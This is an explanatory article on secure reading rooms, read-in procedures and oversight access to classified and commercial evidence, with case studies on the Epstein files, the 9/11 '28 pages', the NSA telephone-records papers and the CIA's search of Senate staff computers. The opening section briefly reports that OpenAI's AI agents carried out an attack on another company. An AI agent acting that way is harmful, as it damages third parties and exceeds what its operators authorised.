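# Secure reading rooms and read-in procedures for government review of sensitive evidence

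## What a reading room is and what being read in means

A secure reading room is a controlled place where approved people examine material they may not copy or take away. Governments keep such rooms for intelligence reports and draft trade treaties, statistical agencies for tax and health records, and companies set them up when an opponent in a lawsuit needs to inspect their source code. Readers of the most closely held government secrets first go through a read-in, in which an official explains the rules, takes their signature and gives them access to one restricted body of information. AI companies have also begun to give outsiders access. In 2026 OpenAI allowed researchers from two outside organisations to examine its internal records of an attack its AI agents had carried out on another company, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

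All these arrangements deal with a conflict between an overseer, who has to judge evidence, and the evidence's holder, who fears that any copy will leak. The overseer is the legislator, regulator, inspector general or court entitled to review somebody's conduct. The holder is the agency or company that has the evidence, and its own conduct is often under review. An overseer who has not seen the material cannot tell whether the holder's fear is well founded or an excuse.

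The holder of sensitive evidence usually either gives the overseer copies or writes a summary. Copies let the overseer read at leisure, consult experts and check later testimony against the text, but the holder then cannot control who makes further copies. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information in the United States, requires officials who send such information outside the executive branch to ensure that it receives equivalent protection there, but a sender can demand that protection more easily than verify it. With a summary, nothing leaks, but the overseer must judge the holder by the holder's own account and cannot tell what it omits.

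A heavily redacted copy has much the same defect as a summary. In January 2026 the US Justice Department published more than 3 million pages of its files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, many of them heavily blacked out. Representatives Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna, who had co-written the law behind the release, objected that Congress could not assess the department's handling of the case without the complete record, as The Independent's *Congress members will be able to view unredacted Epstein files* reports. The department responded by setting up a reading room where members of Congress could view unredacted versions on department computers.

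### Access without custody

A reading room gives an overseer access to sensitive evidence while the holder keeps custody of it. The US Defense Security Service's *Glossary Handbook* defines access as the "ability and opportunity to obtain knowledge of classified information". Custody is possession of the material itself. Copies give the overseer both access and custody, while a summary gives neither.

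The overseer pays for that. She cannot reread a page on the night before a hearing or run her own search software over the files, and if the holder later produces a different version she has only her memory to set against it. How much the holder gains depends on the material. A reader can memorise the one damaging line of a memo, so a room protects short texts poorly against a reader who is willing to talk. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, are another matter. Whoever copies them can run the model, but a large model has billions of them and nobody can carry them out in the head, so a room that reliably prevents electronic copying protects them almost completely. (Looking at the numbers would tell an overseer very little. She would need to run the model, on a computer that somebody provides inside the room.)

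### Clearances, compartments and the read-in

Guards and locked doors cannot stop a reader from remembering, so classified information is also subject to rules about the reader. These rules start with how the information is classified. The President's order sets three levels by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

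A person may see classified information if an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know, meaning that a particular task requires this particular information. The finding of eligibility follows a background check and is usually called a security clearance. A Defense Department pamphlet reproduced by The Black Vault requires whoever holds the information to confirm the visitor's identity, clearance and need to know before disclosing anything. This works well enough between colleagues, but less well when the visitor has come to investigate the office that does the checking. The statute on access procedures, in the text published by GovInfo, expressly preserves agency heads' power to deny or terminate access where national security requires it. To meet an imminent threat to life, an agency head may also show classified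 information to people who are not otherwise eligible for it.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is US intelligence material that requires a separate read-in on top of a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *What is Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2014) explains that a Top Secret clearance does not include SCI access, though applicants often assume it does. The person must also need the information and be "read into the program". Special access programs restrict other secrets that face an exceptional threat in the same way, and the order requires departments to keep the number of such programs to an absolute minimum.

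The read-in is a short formal procedure. The Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Security Briefing* describes the usual sequence for a newly cleared employee, who attends a briefing and then signs Standard Form 312, a contract with the government never to disclose classified information to an unauthorised person. The employee must still show a need to know before seeing any classified information. U.S. Army guidance adds a spoken attestation for a first admission to Top Secret, SCI or a special access program. The person says aloud that he or she understands the duty to protect the information, then immediately signs a document in front of a witness. When the need for SCI ends, a security officer debriefs the person, who signs again to acknowledge the debriefing.

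A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room that officials have accredited for storing and discussing SCI. Both Congress and the agencies have SCIFs. House of Representatives offices may store Top Secret material only in a certified SCIF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

Originator control is the holder's right to veto further sharing of its material. Under the President's order, an agency that has received classified information from another agency may normally share it with a third, so long as the recipients meet the three conditions. The originating agency can override this default by marking the document as requiring its prior consent, and documents older than the order generally require consent. This matters a good deal to overseers, because an office can have a report in its safe but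 lack the authority to show it to an expert who could explain it.

### Commercial secrets

The US government may classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a company's source code, test results and internal messages normally fall outside the classification system. A safety test that a company runs for the government could fall inside it. No government clearance exists for ordinary company secrets, so a visitor with a Top Secret clearance has no better claim to see them than anyone else.

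Contracts, statutes or court orders, rather than clearance rules, protect a company's confidential information. Employees and visitors sign confidentiality agreements. Trade-secret law lets the owner sue people who wrongfully take or disclose the information, and theft of trade secrets can be a federal crime. In litigation, a judge can issue a protective order that lists who may see the other side's documents and for what purpose. Unlike clearance rules, these terms are open to negotiation, and a company that is not legally compelled to give access can refuse. Trade-secret law also gives companies a reason to prefer a reading room to handing over copies. It protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, so a company that hands out documents without conditions weakens its legal position.

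### One reader's visit

Representative Pramila Jayapal's visit to the Justice Department in February 2026 is unusually well documented because it ended in a quarrel. She went to read the Epstein files, which were not classified, so she needed no clearance and no read-in. Otherwise, her visit would be familiar to someone who reads intelligence reports.

The Justice Department invited all 535 members of Congress to read the unredacted Epstein files, but it asked for 24 hours' notice and barred their staff. The room was open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and visitors left their electronic devices outside, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ to allow Congress to view unredacted Epstein files starting Monday*. A reader of SCI would have completed the briefing, the attestation and the signature before entering the room.

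Inside, a department employee logged Jayapal into one of four computers. Department staff stayed in the room, and at one point one of them sat directly behind her with a view of her screen. She could bring notes in, but staff told her to write only on pads that the department supplied. Jayapal described this to Lybrand, Grayer and Raju (2026), as reported in *House speaker condemns Trump Justice Department monitoring of lawmakers’ Epstein document review*.

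Classified rooms can be stricter. Some years earlier, Massie had asked to read 28 secret pages from the report of Congress's inquiry into the September 11, 2001, attacks. He made an appointment with the House intelligence committee, which had a single copy, and an escort took him to a soundproof room three floors underground, The District Sentinel reported. He read under close observation, with no staff and no notes, according to *Congressmen Reiterate Call for Release of 9/11 Secrets*, published by a campaign for the pages' release. In 2014 the same committee refused a Florida congressman's request to see the pages, according to *Florida congressman denied access to censored pages from Congress 9/11 report* (Christensen, 2014).

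Reading rooms also control what readers take out. The President's order requires anyone who extracts or summarises classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. A reader's handwritten notes can therefore be classified Secret, and nobody may take them off official premises without authorisation. An exit check enforces this rule. Rooms for research data also use output checking, which means reviewing every table or draft before release.

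People who are read in must then keep what they learn secret. Signers of Standard Form 312 promise "never" to disclose classified information. The Justice Department was vaguer in its letter to Congress, reminding members to obey legal restrictions on sharing without saying which ones.

### Five questions to ask of any room

The Congressional Research Service groups the safeguards on classified information in Congress by who may have access, what they may see and in what form, where and when they may see it, and how they may use it afterwards. That list takes the setting for granted. For comparing rooms with different owners, five questions serve better:

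1. Who controls the room?
2. Who selects the material?
3. Who may help the reader?
4. What may leave?
5. What may the reader do with what was learned?

The dispute over Jayapal's visit was about control of the reading room. Photographers at a House hearing caught Attorney General Pam Bondi with a printout headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History", which listed documents that Jayapal had apparently reviewed. The department said it logs all searches on its systems to protect against the release of victims' information, but did not explain why Bondi had brought the log to a hearing at which Jayapal would question her, AP (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson, an ally of the administration, called the tracking inappropriate, and Representative Jamie Raskin asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Logging is a defensible precaution, since an inquiry into a leak has to start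 from a record of who saw what. The problem is that whoever runs the room can read the log and learn what the overseer is looking for, and in this case the room was run by the department Jayapal was overseeing.

The selection of documents is harder for a reader to judge than redaction, because black bars show where text was removed but nothing on the screen shows that a document is missing. The Justice Department showed members of Congress the 3 million pages it had published and withheld about 2.5 million others entirely. ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic readers said the department had wrongly blacked out parts of the pages it did show.

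How much of the offered access a reader can use depends on how much help they have. At a page a minute, members using all four computers from opening to closing time would have needed more than five years to read 3 million pages. Raskin asked the department to admit senior congressional staff for this review. The case for help is even stronger when the material is technical.

The rules on what may be taken out of the reading room determine whether an overseer leaves with evidence or only a memory of it. A certified extract can persuade a colleague who was not there. Notes on a supplied pad are less persuasive, and a reader who could not take notes can offer only her own account.

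The last question, about use, can determine whether anyone reads the material at all. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Psst, It's Classified. Don't Read It Before You Vote* relays a *Boston Globe* finding that only about a dozen of the 327 House members who voted for an intelligence bill had read its classified parts. Some said they stayed away because readers had to say less in debate, where they might let a secret slip. "It's a trap," said Representative Russ Carnahan. These members had reason to excuse themselves, and the need for an appointment and the ban on aides probably deterred some of them as well. Still, members do have to choose between speaking freely about the subject and knowing what they are voting on.

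### Removing evidence and pointing to it

Employees who report wrongdoing need reading rooms because they can be punished severely for taking evidence out themselves. Taking it out gives the overseer proof that no longer depends on the holder's cooperation, but removing classified documents without authorisation breaks the rules whatever the motive, and the sanctions for failing to protect such information include criminal ones. Removing company documents usually breaches the employment contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it protects them only from liability under trade-secret law and does not excuse unlawful access to files. Employers also treat mishandling information as a ground for dismissal. KJZZ reported that OpenAI gave this reason for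 firing three safety employees in autumn 2026, and that the employees dispute it.

The employee can instead take nothing and say where the evidence is, giving the evaluation, the date, the folder and the name it is under. This is safer, but a description of a classified document can itself disclose classified information, so the listener may need a clearance, and an employer may regard the conversation as a leak. The larger weakness is that the description proves nothing until someone checks the file. If no overseer can read the file, whoever holds it can deny the account, and the only evidence is one employee's word. The President's order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but that rule also does little good unless someone outside the office concerned can read the document.

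A pointer also makes a reading room more useful to the overseer, because she can ask for a named file instead of having to accept the holder's selection. If the holder cannot produce the file, she has learned something. But the holder may alter or delete it before she arrives, unless someone has ordered its preservation. A search log of the kind that Bondi carried could also expose the source. If an overseer's first query is for an obscure test report that only six people have ever opened, the holder has reason to suspect those six.

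## Classified reading rooms of the US congressional intelligence committees

The House and Senate intelligence committees run their own secure rooms, so Congress holds the log of who read what, unlike at the Justice Department, where the agency under review holds it. Congress created both committees in the 1970s, after revelations of abuses by the intelligence agencies, to oversee those agencies on behalf of all its members. Committee members routinely read classified reports. Other members of Congress vote on the same surveillance laws and intelligence budgets but depend on the committees for access to the evidence.

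### Storage, logs and notes

The House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for the 119th Congress (2025–2027) require a Capitol Police officer outside the entrance at all times. Staff accept classified documents on the committee's behalf, keep them in approved storage and enter each one in a registry with a number and a brief description. Nobody may take a document out except on official committee business.

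Committee members can use the registry to see which documents they have not yet read, but the rules open it only to them and their staff. A representative from outside the committee has to learn about a document some other way. The registry covers only documents that remain in the committee's possession, so it need not list a report that an agency brings over and takes back after the reading.

The Senate committee works in much the same way. The *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025) require staff to keep classified papers in security containers inside the committee's SCIF and number them in a registry. Papers that leave on committee business must be back in the SCIF for the night.

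Notes taken by a House member from outside the House intelligence committee remain committee information, and the committee stores them unless it votes to let the member keep them somewhere secure. The committee's security director records each outside reader's name, what they saw, and the dates their access began and ended. The Senate committee records what it passes to other senators, and its security director may collect notes from anyone who attends a closed meeting.

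### Oaths instead of clearances

Members of Congress do not hold security clearances. The Senate committee says they have access to classified information "by virtue of their office". If members needed clearances, the executive agencies they review would help decide which members could review them. Aides need clearances, and each chamber limits how many cleared aides a member's personal office may have.

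The House relies on an oath instead. Since 1995, every representative, officer and employee of the House has had to swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information received in House service "except as authorized by the House of Representatives or in accordance with its Rules", according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of the intelligence committee take a second oath, under which only the committee or the House can authorise disclosure. Neither oath mentions the President's permission. The Senate does not require its members to take a secrecy oath, and a 1993 attempt to impose one on both chambers failed.

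The President may limit notice of a covert operation to the Gang of Eight instead of informing the full intelligence committees. The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking members of the two committees. Grounds for this limit include urgency, extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, and the extreme sensitivity of the information. By custom, agencies also share some other sensitive matters only with the four committee leaders, known as the Four Corners.

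Under the House rules, the committee's chair may also agree to a written request from the executive branch to keep particular papers from the committee's own members, after consulting the ranking member. The Senate committee's rules, by contrast, give each member access at all times to all papers the committee receives.

### How an outside member asks to read

A representative from outside the committee who wants to read a document must write to the committee, justify the request specifically and explain the need for access. The committee then decides by record vote. It can grant the request wholly or partly, refuse it, supply the information in another form, or open the material to every member of the House. Before voting it must consider four things:

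- how sensitive the information is to national defense or the confidential conduct of foreign relations;
- how likely it is that someone will disclose it, directly or indirectly;
- the member's jurisdictional interest, such as a seat on a committee that handles the subject;
- any other concern, constitutional or otherwise, that affects the public interest.

That list omits a member's need to understand a bill before voting on it. The R Street Institute's *Strengthening Congressional Oversight of the Intelligence Community* (2016) criticised an earlier version of the rule for leaving out members' constitutional duty to legislate. It cited news accounts of requests left unanswered for more than six weeks, and of refusals where the member never learned the vote total. The institute wanted the committee to report publicly on any request still pending after 45 days, and to open its holdings to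 any member on request, except for covert actions that the law reserves for the leadership. The current rules still set no deadline beyond "the earliest practicable opportunity". A member who disagrees with a refusal can object in writing, and the same committee then votes again.

One argument for the restriction is that each extra reader could leak, and the House has 435 members. But the House Armed Services Committee, which also holds military secrets, commits to ensuring access for any representative who asks and has the appropriate clearance and need to know.

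The House committee must consult the Director of National Intelligence before it acts on a request from a House member outside the committee, and if it grants access, it must notify the agency that supplied the document. A representative following up a tip from inside that agency therefore cannot count on reading the file without the agency finding out, even though Congress controls the room.

The intelligence committee's chair can admit chairs and ranking members of other House committees without the committee vote that other members need, and may demand access to the other committee's secrets in return.

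Senators outside the intelligence committee can get access to classified material more easily than representatives outside the House committee, who need that committee's vote. A member of the Senate committee may show most classified material to another senator without anyone's prior approval, provided that the recipient needs it for an official purpose and the sharing is part of routine committee work. The classified annex to the annual intelligence bill is an exception.

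### What a reader may do afterwards

Outsiders must sign a promise to follow the House committee's handling rules before they read anything in its possession. The committee's members and staff must keep its secrets for life, including unclassified information they heard in closed session.

The committees can lawfully publish classified information. The Senate procedure is in section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which established the committee in 1976. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) describes how it works when the executive branch wants the information kept secret. The committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, then notifies the President. It may publish after five days unless the President has personally objected in writing, given reasons and certified that the threat to the national interest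 outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If the President objects, the committee, by majority vote, or the two party leaders, acting jointly, may refer the dispute to the full Senate for a decision.

Any member of the House intelligence committee can require it to consider whether to bring a matter to the attention of the full House. If the committee votes to do so, it must consider asking for a closed session of the House or disclosing the matter publicly under House Rule X.

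Committee leaders prefer to avoid a confrontation. In 2014 the Senate committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, wanted to publish its report on CIA detention and interrogation, which staff had researched in a room run by the CIA. She did not ask the committee for a section 8 vote. Point of Order objected in *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) that she had never explained why.

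A member can also disclose classified information alone. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody may question members "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress, so prosecutors cannot charge a representative for reading a secret aloud on the House floor. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected the reading.

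The clause does not stop a member's own chamber from punishing a disclosure. The ethics committee in each chamber can investigate a member for leaking intelligence, and the Constitution allows the House and the Senate to discipline or expel their members. Staff have less protection. They can lose their clearances and their jobs, and the Senate's security office can refer an intentional violation to the Justice Department.

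Informal punishment may deter members more than formal punishment. In *Massie: Keeping 28 Pages Secret Threatens National Security*, published by the campaign for the pages' release, Representative Thomas Massie explained why he would not read the secret pages on the September 11 attacks into the record. He had no copy and could not take his phone into the room, and he said that if he read the pages out, "they’ll never give me a secret document again". His fear was realistic, since the House committee can refuse a request for access on the grounds that disclosure is likely.

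### The 28 pages

The pages Massie had read came from an 838-page report that the two intelligence committees completed in December 2002, after a joint inquiry into the attacks. The George W. Bush administration classified a 28-page section on possible foreign support for the hijackers, including support from people connected to the Saudi government. The published report had an obvious gap, so any member of Congress could know the pages existed. Members who got their committee's permission could read them under the same conditions as Massie.

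From December 2013, Representatives Walter Jones and Stephen Lynch urged their colleagues to go and read the pages. Jones also introduced a resolution asking President Obama to release them. A year later the resolution had 21 co-sponsors, according to the Florida Bulldog, a news site. The chairman and vice chairman of the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks after Congress did, also supported release.

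Few representatives took up the invitation. A spokesman for the House committee's chairman told The Hill that the committee had granted more than 30 requests during the 113th Congress (January 2013 to December 2014). *Report Confirms Very Low 28-Pages Readership on Capitol Hill*, also from the release campaign, called that total disappointing. Even if every request came from a different representative who kept the appointment, these readers probably made up less than a tenth of the House. The figure excludes the committee's own members, who did not need to ask.

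This is probably due more to lack of interest than to obstruction, but permission was not automatic. *Grayson to Submit New Request to Read 28 Secret Pages on 9/11* reports that Florida congressman Alan Grayson had to prepare a second request after the committee turned him down in 2014.

Reading the pages affected some members' work as legislators. Representative Rick Nolan said it made him much more supportive of a bill to let victims sue those who had enabled the attacks. Jones, Lynch and Massie all criticised the continued secrecy, but they could not quote the text to colleagues who had not read it.

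The committees released the pages, with some redactions, on July 15, 2016. According to *7 Unanswered Questions About the 28 Pages Declassification*, the release followed a declassification review led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so the committees had waited for the executive branch instead of overriding it. The release revived speculation about Saudi links to the hijackers, but PBS's *After 13-year wait, 28 secret pages of 9/11 inquiry released* (2016) noted that later US investigations had never substantiated those allegations. For more than 13 years, the public could not compare the pages with those later findings.

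### The papers on bulk telephone records

The second episode concerned a program that public information gave most members no reason to ask about. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under a secret court's interpretation of section 215 of the Patriot Act. Section 215 would expire at the end of 2009 unless Congress renewed it. That September, the House committee's chairman, Silvestre Reyes, asked the Justice Department for a document describing the program.

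The Justice Department (2009) sent a five-page paper on December 14, agreeing that all members should have access to the information while they considered renewal. Its covering letter set the conditions:

- only members, and cleared staff of the intelligence committee, the Judiciary Committee and the leadership, could read it;
- they had to read it in the committee's offices, within a limited period;
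- nobody could photocopy it or take notes out of the room;
- committee staff would be present throughout, and executive branch officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions.

A member's personal aides were not on the list. The department planned similar conditions for the Senate.

The paper disclosed that the NSA was obtaining records of "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States. The records showed numbers, dates and times but not what anyone said. The department also acknowledged compliance problems, which it attributed to complex technology and human error, and wrote that nobody had found bad faith.

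A member who spent half an hour reading the paper would have known far more about the program than the public did. But the paper was a summary written by the holder of the evidence, and it argued for keeping the program. Only the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court orders and legal filings that would have let a reader test that argument.

The timing made the offer less useful. After a short extension of the law, the leaders of the Senate committee wrote to their colleagues about the paper on February 23, 2010. Reyes wrote to House members on February 24, and the House passed a further extension on February 25. A representative who relied on Reyes's letter had about a day to visit the committee's offices, read the paper and decide how to respond.

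The law came up for renewal again the next year. On February 2, 2011, Assistant Attorney General Ronald Weich sent an updated paper to the House committee's new chairman, Mike Rogers, and its ranking member, Dutch Ruppersberger (Weich, 2011). The Senate committee also received the paper and told all senators about it on February 8. Another short extension then moved the deadline to May 27, according to a U.S. Senate committee report.

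The House committee did not offer the 2011 paper to other representatives. Justin Amash, a Republican critic of the program, told the Guardian in 2013 that the committee had confirmed to him that it never told them about the document (Common Dreams, 2013). The committee's spokeswoman, Susan Phalen, did not dispute that it had withheld the paper. She said Rogers had instead held classified briefings and invited every member, because the document "by itself did not fully explain the programs" (International Business Times, *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*).

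Phalen's defence has some force, because members can ask questions at a briefing and she said the briefings covered everything in the document. She also complained that some of the committee's critics had not bothered to attend, according to Benton Institute's *House Intel panel blasts critics who skipped NSA briefings*. Rogers made the same complaint to the Washington Post, saying that "very few members" accepted his invitations to quarterly staff briefings on counterterrorism (quoted in emptywheel's *Mike Rogers’ Double Secret Invitation to Dance*, 2013).

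A briefing is a poor substitute for reading the text. The briefer chooses the order and emphasis, and members who have never heard of a program do not know which questions would reveal it. They also cannot go back the next day to check the wording. The committee's choice of a briefing hurt newcomers most, because representatives first elected in 2010 took office too late to read the 2009 paper. International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* points out that many of them voted on renewal in 2011 without having seen either version.

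It is also unclear whether members received a letter about a 2012 document on a related surveillance law. Rogers and Ruppersberger declined to tell Politico whether they had sent one, and congressional sources could not recall one, according to emptywheel's *Shorter Rupp* (2013).

### Whether Congress "had access"

The Justice Department nevertheless used these arrangements to defend the program. In a letter that NPR obtained, Weich argued that Congress knew the secret uses of section 215 in detail and had still renewed it by overwhelming margins in May 2011 (KPBS, 2013). In 2013 the administration turned this into a legal argument. Courts generally presume that when Congress re-enacts a law unchanged, it adopts any official interpretation it knows of, so its votes could count as approval of bulk collection if it knew about the practice.

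The word "access" covers several different situations, and the record of who actually read the material is thin.

| Material | Who could read it | Who knew of it | Who read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pages, House, 2013–14 | Committee members, and others with its permission | Everyone, from the published report | More than 30 requests granted; number of readers unknown |
| 2009 paper | All 535 members | All, by letters sent in February 2010 | Unknown |
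| 2011 paper, Senate | All 100 senators | All, by a letter of February 8 | Unknown |
| 2011 paper, House | Committee members | Committee members; others received invitations to briefings | Unknown |

The claim that all members had access to the 2009 paper is accurate but generous, given how late the letters went out. For the 2011 paper, the claim is true of the Senate but not the House. The committees' logs should show who came to read, but the logs are not public, so neither the department nor its critics could prove how many members knew what they were voting for.

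In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the telephone program violated section 215. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had brought the lawsuit. The court also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law. It reasoned that many members had not known about the program and that the House committee had not shared the 2011 paper with the rest of the House.

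## The Senate torture inquiry in a reading room run by the CIA

In 2009, Senate intelligence committee staff began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They worked in a building the CIA leased, on computers the CIA ran, rather than in the committee's own secure rooms, where the Senate controls the storage and the logs. The inquiry produced a 6,300-page study and led to a dispute in which the Justice Department received criminal referrals about both sides.

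The inquiry grew out of a December 2007 New York Times report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables described the same sessions, and he let two of its staff members read them at the CIA on nights and weekends. They found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. On March 5, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review, as its chair, Dianne Feinstein, recounted in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), a Senate floor speech.

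### The terms of 2009

The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, by then the CIA's director, offered instead to produce them at a secure site in northern Virginia. In return, the CIA agreed to show the committee unredacted records, including officers' true names and the locations of secret prisons. The committee had threatened to subpoena these records, and the CIA wanted to avoid a long court fight. This account comes from the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), by a board that a later director convened to judge his officers' conduct.

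Feinstein and the vice chairman, Kit Bond, set out their terms in a letter of June 2, 2009, and Panetta replied on June 4. Those letters, an unsigned memorandum and a set of operating procedures contained these main terms:

- the CIA would supply a stand-alone computer system with a network drive for the committee alone;
- CIA technicians could enter that drive, but could not copy or share its contents with colleagues unless the committee authorised it;
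- the staff's notes and drafts would stay in the room but belong to the committee;
- staff would attend a security briefing and sign a nondisclosure agreement for SCI;
- CIA reviewers would check documents before staff took them to the Senate, and would black out the names of junior personnel and of countries that had hosted prisons.

Panetta added that other CIA employees needed to work on the wider system, for example to load documents. But he promised that access to the committee's own drive "will be limited to CIA information technology staff" unless the committee agreed otherwise, according to correspondence released by the CIA (2023). Nobody signed a final agreement, and neither side wrote down what would happen if the CIA suspected a security breach.

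The separation was weaker than the letters implied. The CIA put everything on one network, RDINet, and used access permissions to control which files each person could open. CIA administrators could see the whole network. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist who examined the records for VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, described RDINet as a common file server with different roles for different users.

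A banner at each login warned users that the CIA might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy". It also described all information on the system as government property. But the CIA had acknowledged in a court filing that the work on these computers was "the property of the Committee", as Senator Ron Wyden pointed out in *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (2014).

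### Screening and searching 6.2 million pages

The CIA hired contractors to read every page several times before the committee's staff, who were fully cleared, could see it. The contractors looked for unrelated material and for documents that the President might withhold under executive privilege, the power he claims to keep some internal deliberations from Congress. Feinstein objected that the screening was slow and unnecessary, and that it gave outsiders access to secrets they would not otherwise have seen.

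The contractors screened 6.2 million pages, which arrived unorganised and without an index. The committee had assigned 15 staff members to the inquiry, or more than 400,000 pages per person if divided equally. The staff asked for a search tool, and the CIA installed a Google appliance, a machine that indexes private files and lets users search them by keyword. When staff found an important document, they often printed it or saved a copy on the committee's drive.

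In September 2009 the CIA asked to review all notes based on the interrogation records before committee staff took them out of the building. The committee refused because its staff needed to write about strategy without showing their notes to the executive branch, VICE News reported.

### The documents that disappeared

In May 2010 staff noticed that they could no longer open documents the CIA had already given them. CIA personnel at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed technicians, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the CIA had withdrawn roughly 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in mid-May.

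The CIA's accountability board later counted 926 documents and dated the removal to May. It attributed the removal to a clerical error that had let the documents reach the committee's side before anyone screened them for privilege. The White House then reviewed them, and the CIA returned most and withheld the rest. The CIA apologised on May 17, and the White House counsel promised no more unauthorised removals.

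The episode is nearly as worrying if the cause was innocent. Staff discovered the loss because they already knew some of the documents. Without an index, they could not have noticed that a file was missing if nobody had opened it yet.

One staff member argued that anything the CIA made available on the network belonged to the committee, even if the CIA had released it by mistake. The CIA did not accept this, and the two sides never agreed on when a document became the committee's property.

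### The Panetta review

While the CIA was preparing the records, Panetta asked some of its employees to summarise them. They marked these drafts, now known as the Panetta review, as internal and privileged. The work stopped in early 2010 when a federal prosecutor began his own inquiry, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). Officials told VICE News that it actually stopped because the content was damaging.

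Daniel Jones, the principal author of the Senate study, found the drafts through a keyword search on November 9, 2010. He made copies and shared them with four colleagues. Feinstein said the drafts were no more classified than the rest of the collection, but that they contained an acknowledgment of "significant CIA wrongdoing". Most of the drafts later disappeared from the documents staff could open, though the committee still had its copies.

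Jones most likely saw them because of a fault in the search tool. According to an account of the inspector general's full findings that emptywheel (2015) reproduced, the tool did not enforce access rights between 2009 and April 2013, so a committee search could return files from the CIA's side. On November 1, 2012, a committee staff member told the CIA that the tool was also indexing the staff's own work and asked for a fix, which took another five months.

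Other explanations remain possible. Feinstein would not rule out that the CIA or a whistleblower had released the files deliberately. A contractor on the CIA's security team said the team had concluded that someone went directly to the folder and copied the files, but he did not know how that person had found the folder.

The drafts became important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed some of the Senate study's findings that its own employees had accepted in the review. Committee staff then carried a printed portion of the drafts to a safe in the Hart Senate Office Building. They blacked out the sensitive names themselves and did not submit the pages to the CIA's reviewers.

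Feinstein defended this as lawful and in the spirit of the agreement. The CIA had already destroyed tapes and withdrawn documents, so the staff had good reason to fear losing these as well. But they bypassed an exit check that the committee had accepted in 2009.

### The search of January 2014

In November 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for a complete copy of the review, and the CIA refused in early January. Her request, and passages in the Senate study that resembled the drafts, made a CIA lawyer suspect that the committee already had them. The CIA's board divided what followed into three "looks":

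1. On about January 9 and 10, technicians acting on lawyers' instructions searched the entire network for the drafts' file names and found them on the committee's side.
2. From January 10, counterintelligence staff used existing monitoring data to find out whether committee staff had opened or printed the files. The lawyers told them to look at nothing else on the drive.
3. On January 14 the new director, John Brennan, ordered a halt. The CIA's Office of Security went ahead with its own review anyway. It ran a keyword search across the e-mails of the committee's majority staff and read some of them. The board counted five and said none was of any substance.

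Brennan told Feinstein about the search on January 15 and asked her to return the drafts. He proposed a joint forensic review of the computers, but she declined, citing the separation of powers.

In a January 27 letter, Brennan argued that staff had no right to the drafts because they were privileged, fell outside the agreed dates and did not appear in the CIA's log of what it had provided. Feinstein answered that the committee's requests had no date limit and that the CIA had already handed over thousands of internal documents, some with similar markings. She could not check the log, because the CIA kept it, and her staff could not tell who had put a document on the network.

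On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible computer crime. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the Senate study. Feinstein called the referral a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

### Two verdicts from inside the CIA

The inspector general, David Buckley, concluded in July 2014 that two CIA lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the committee's drive or caused others to do so. He found that the 2009 letters had created a "common understanding" that restricted access, and that the referral against the Senate staff had no factual basis. He also found that the technicians had not been candid in interviews. He did not examine the committee staff's conduct, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary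 of Report* (2014).

The Justice Department declined to criminally investigate either side, so prosecutors never tested the two sides' legal claims in court. It wrote on July 8 that it had an "insufficient basis" to investigate the CIA employees. PBS reported that, according to a CIA spokesman, the officers had acted without malice and were trying to find out how privileged documents had crossed the network and whether there was a breach. Brennan apologised to Feinstein in person but never sent the written apology he had drafted.

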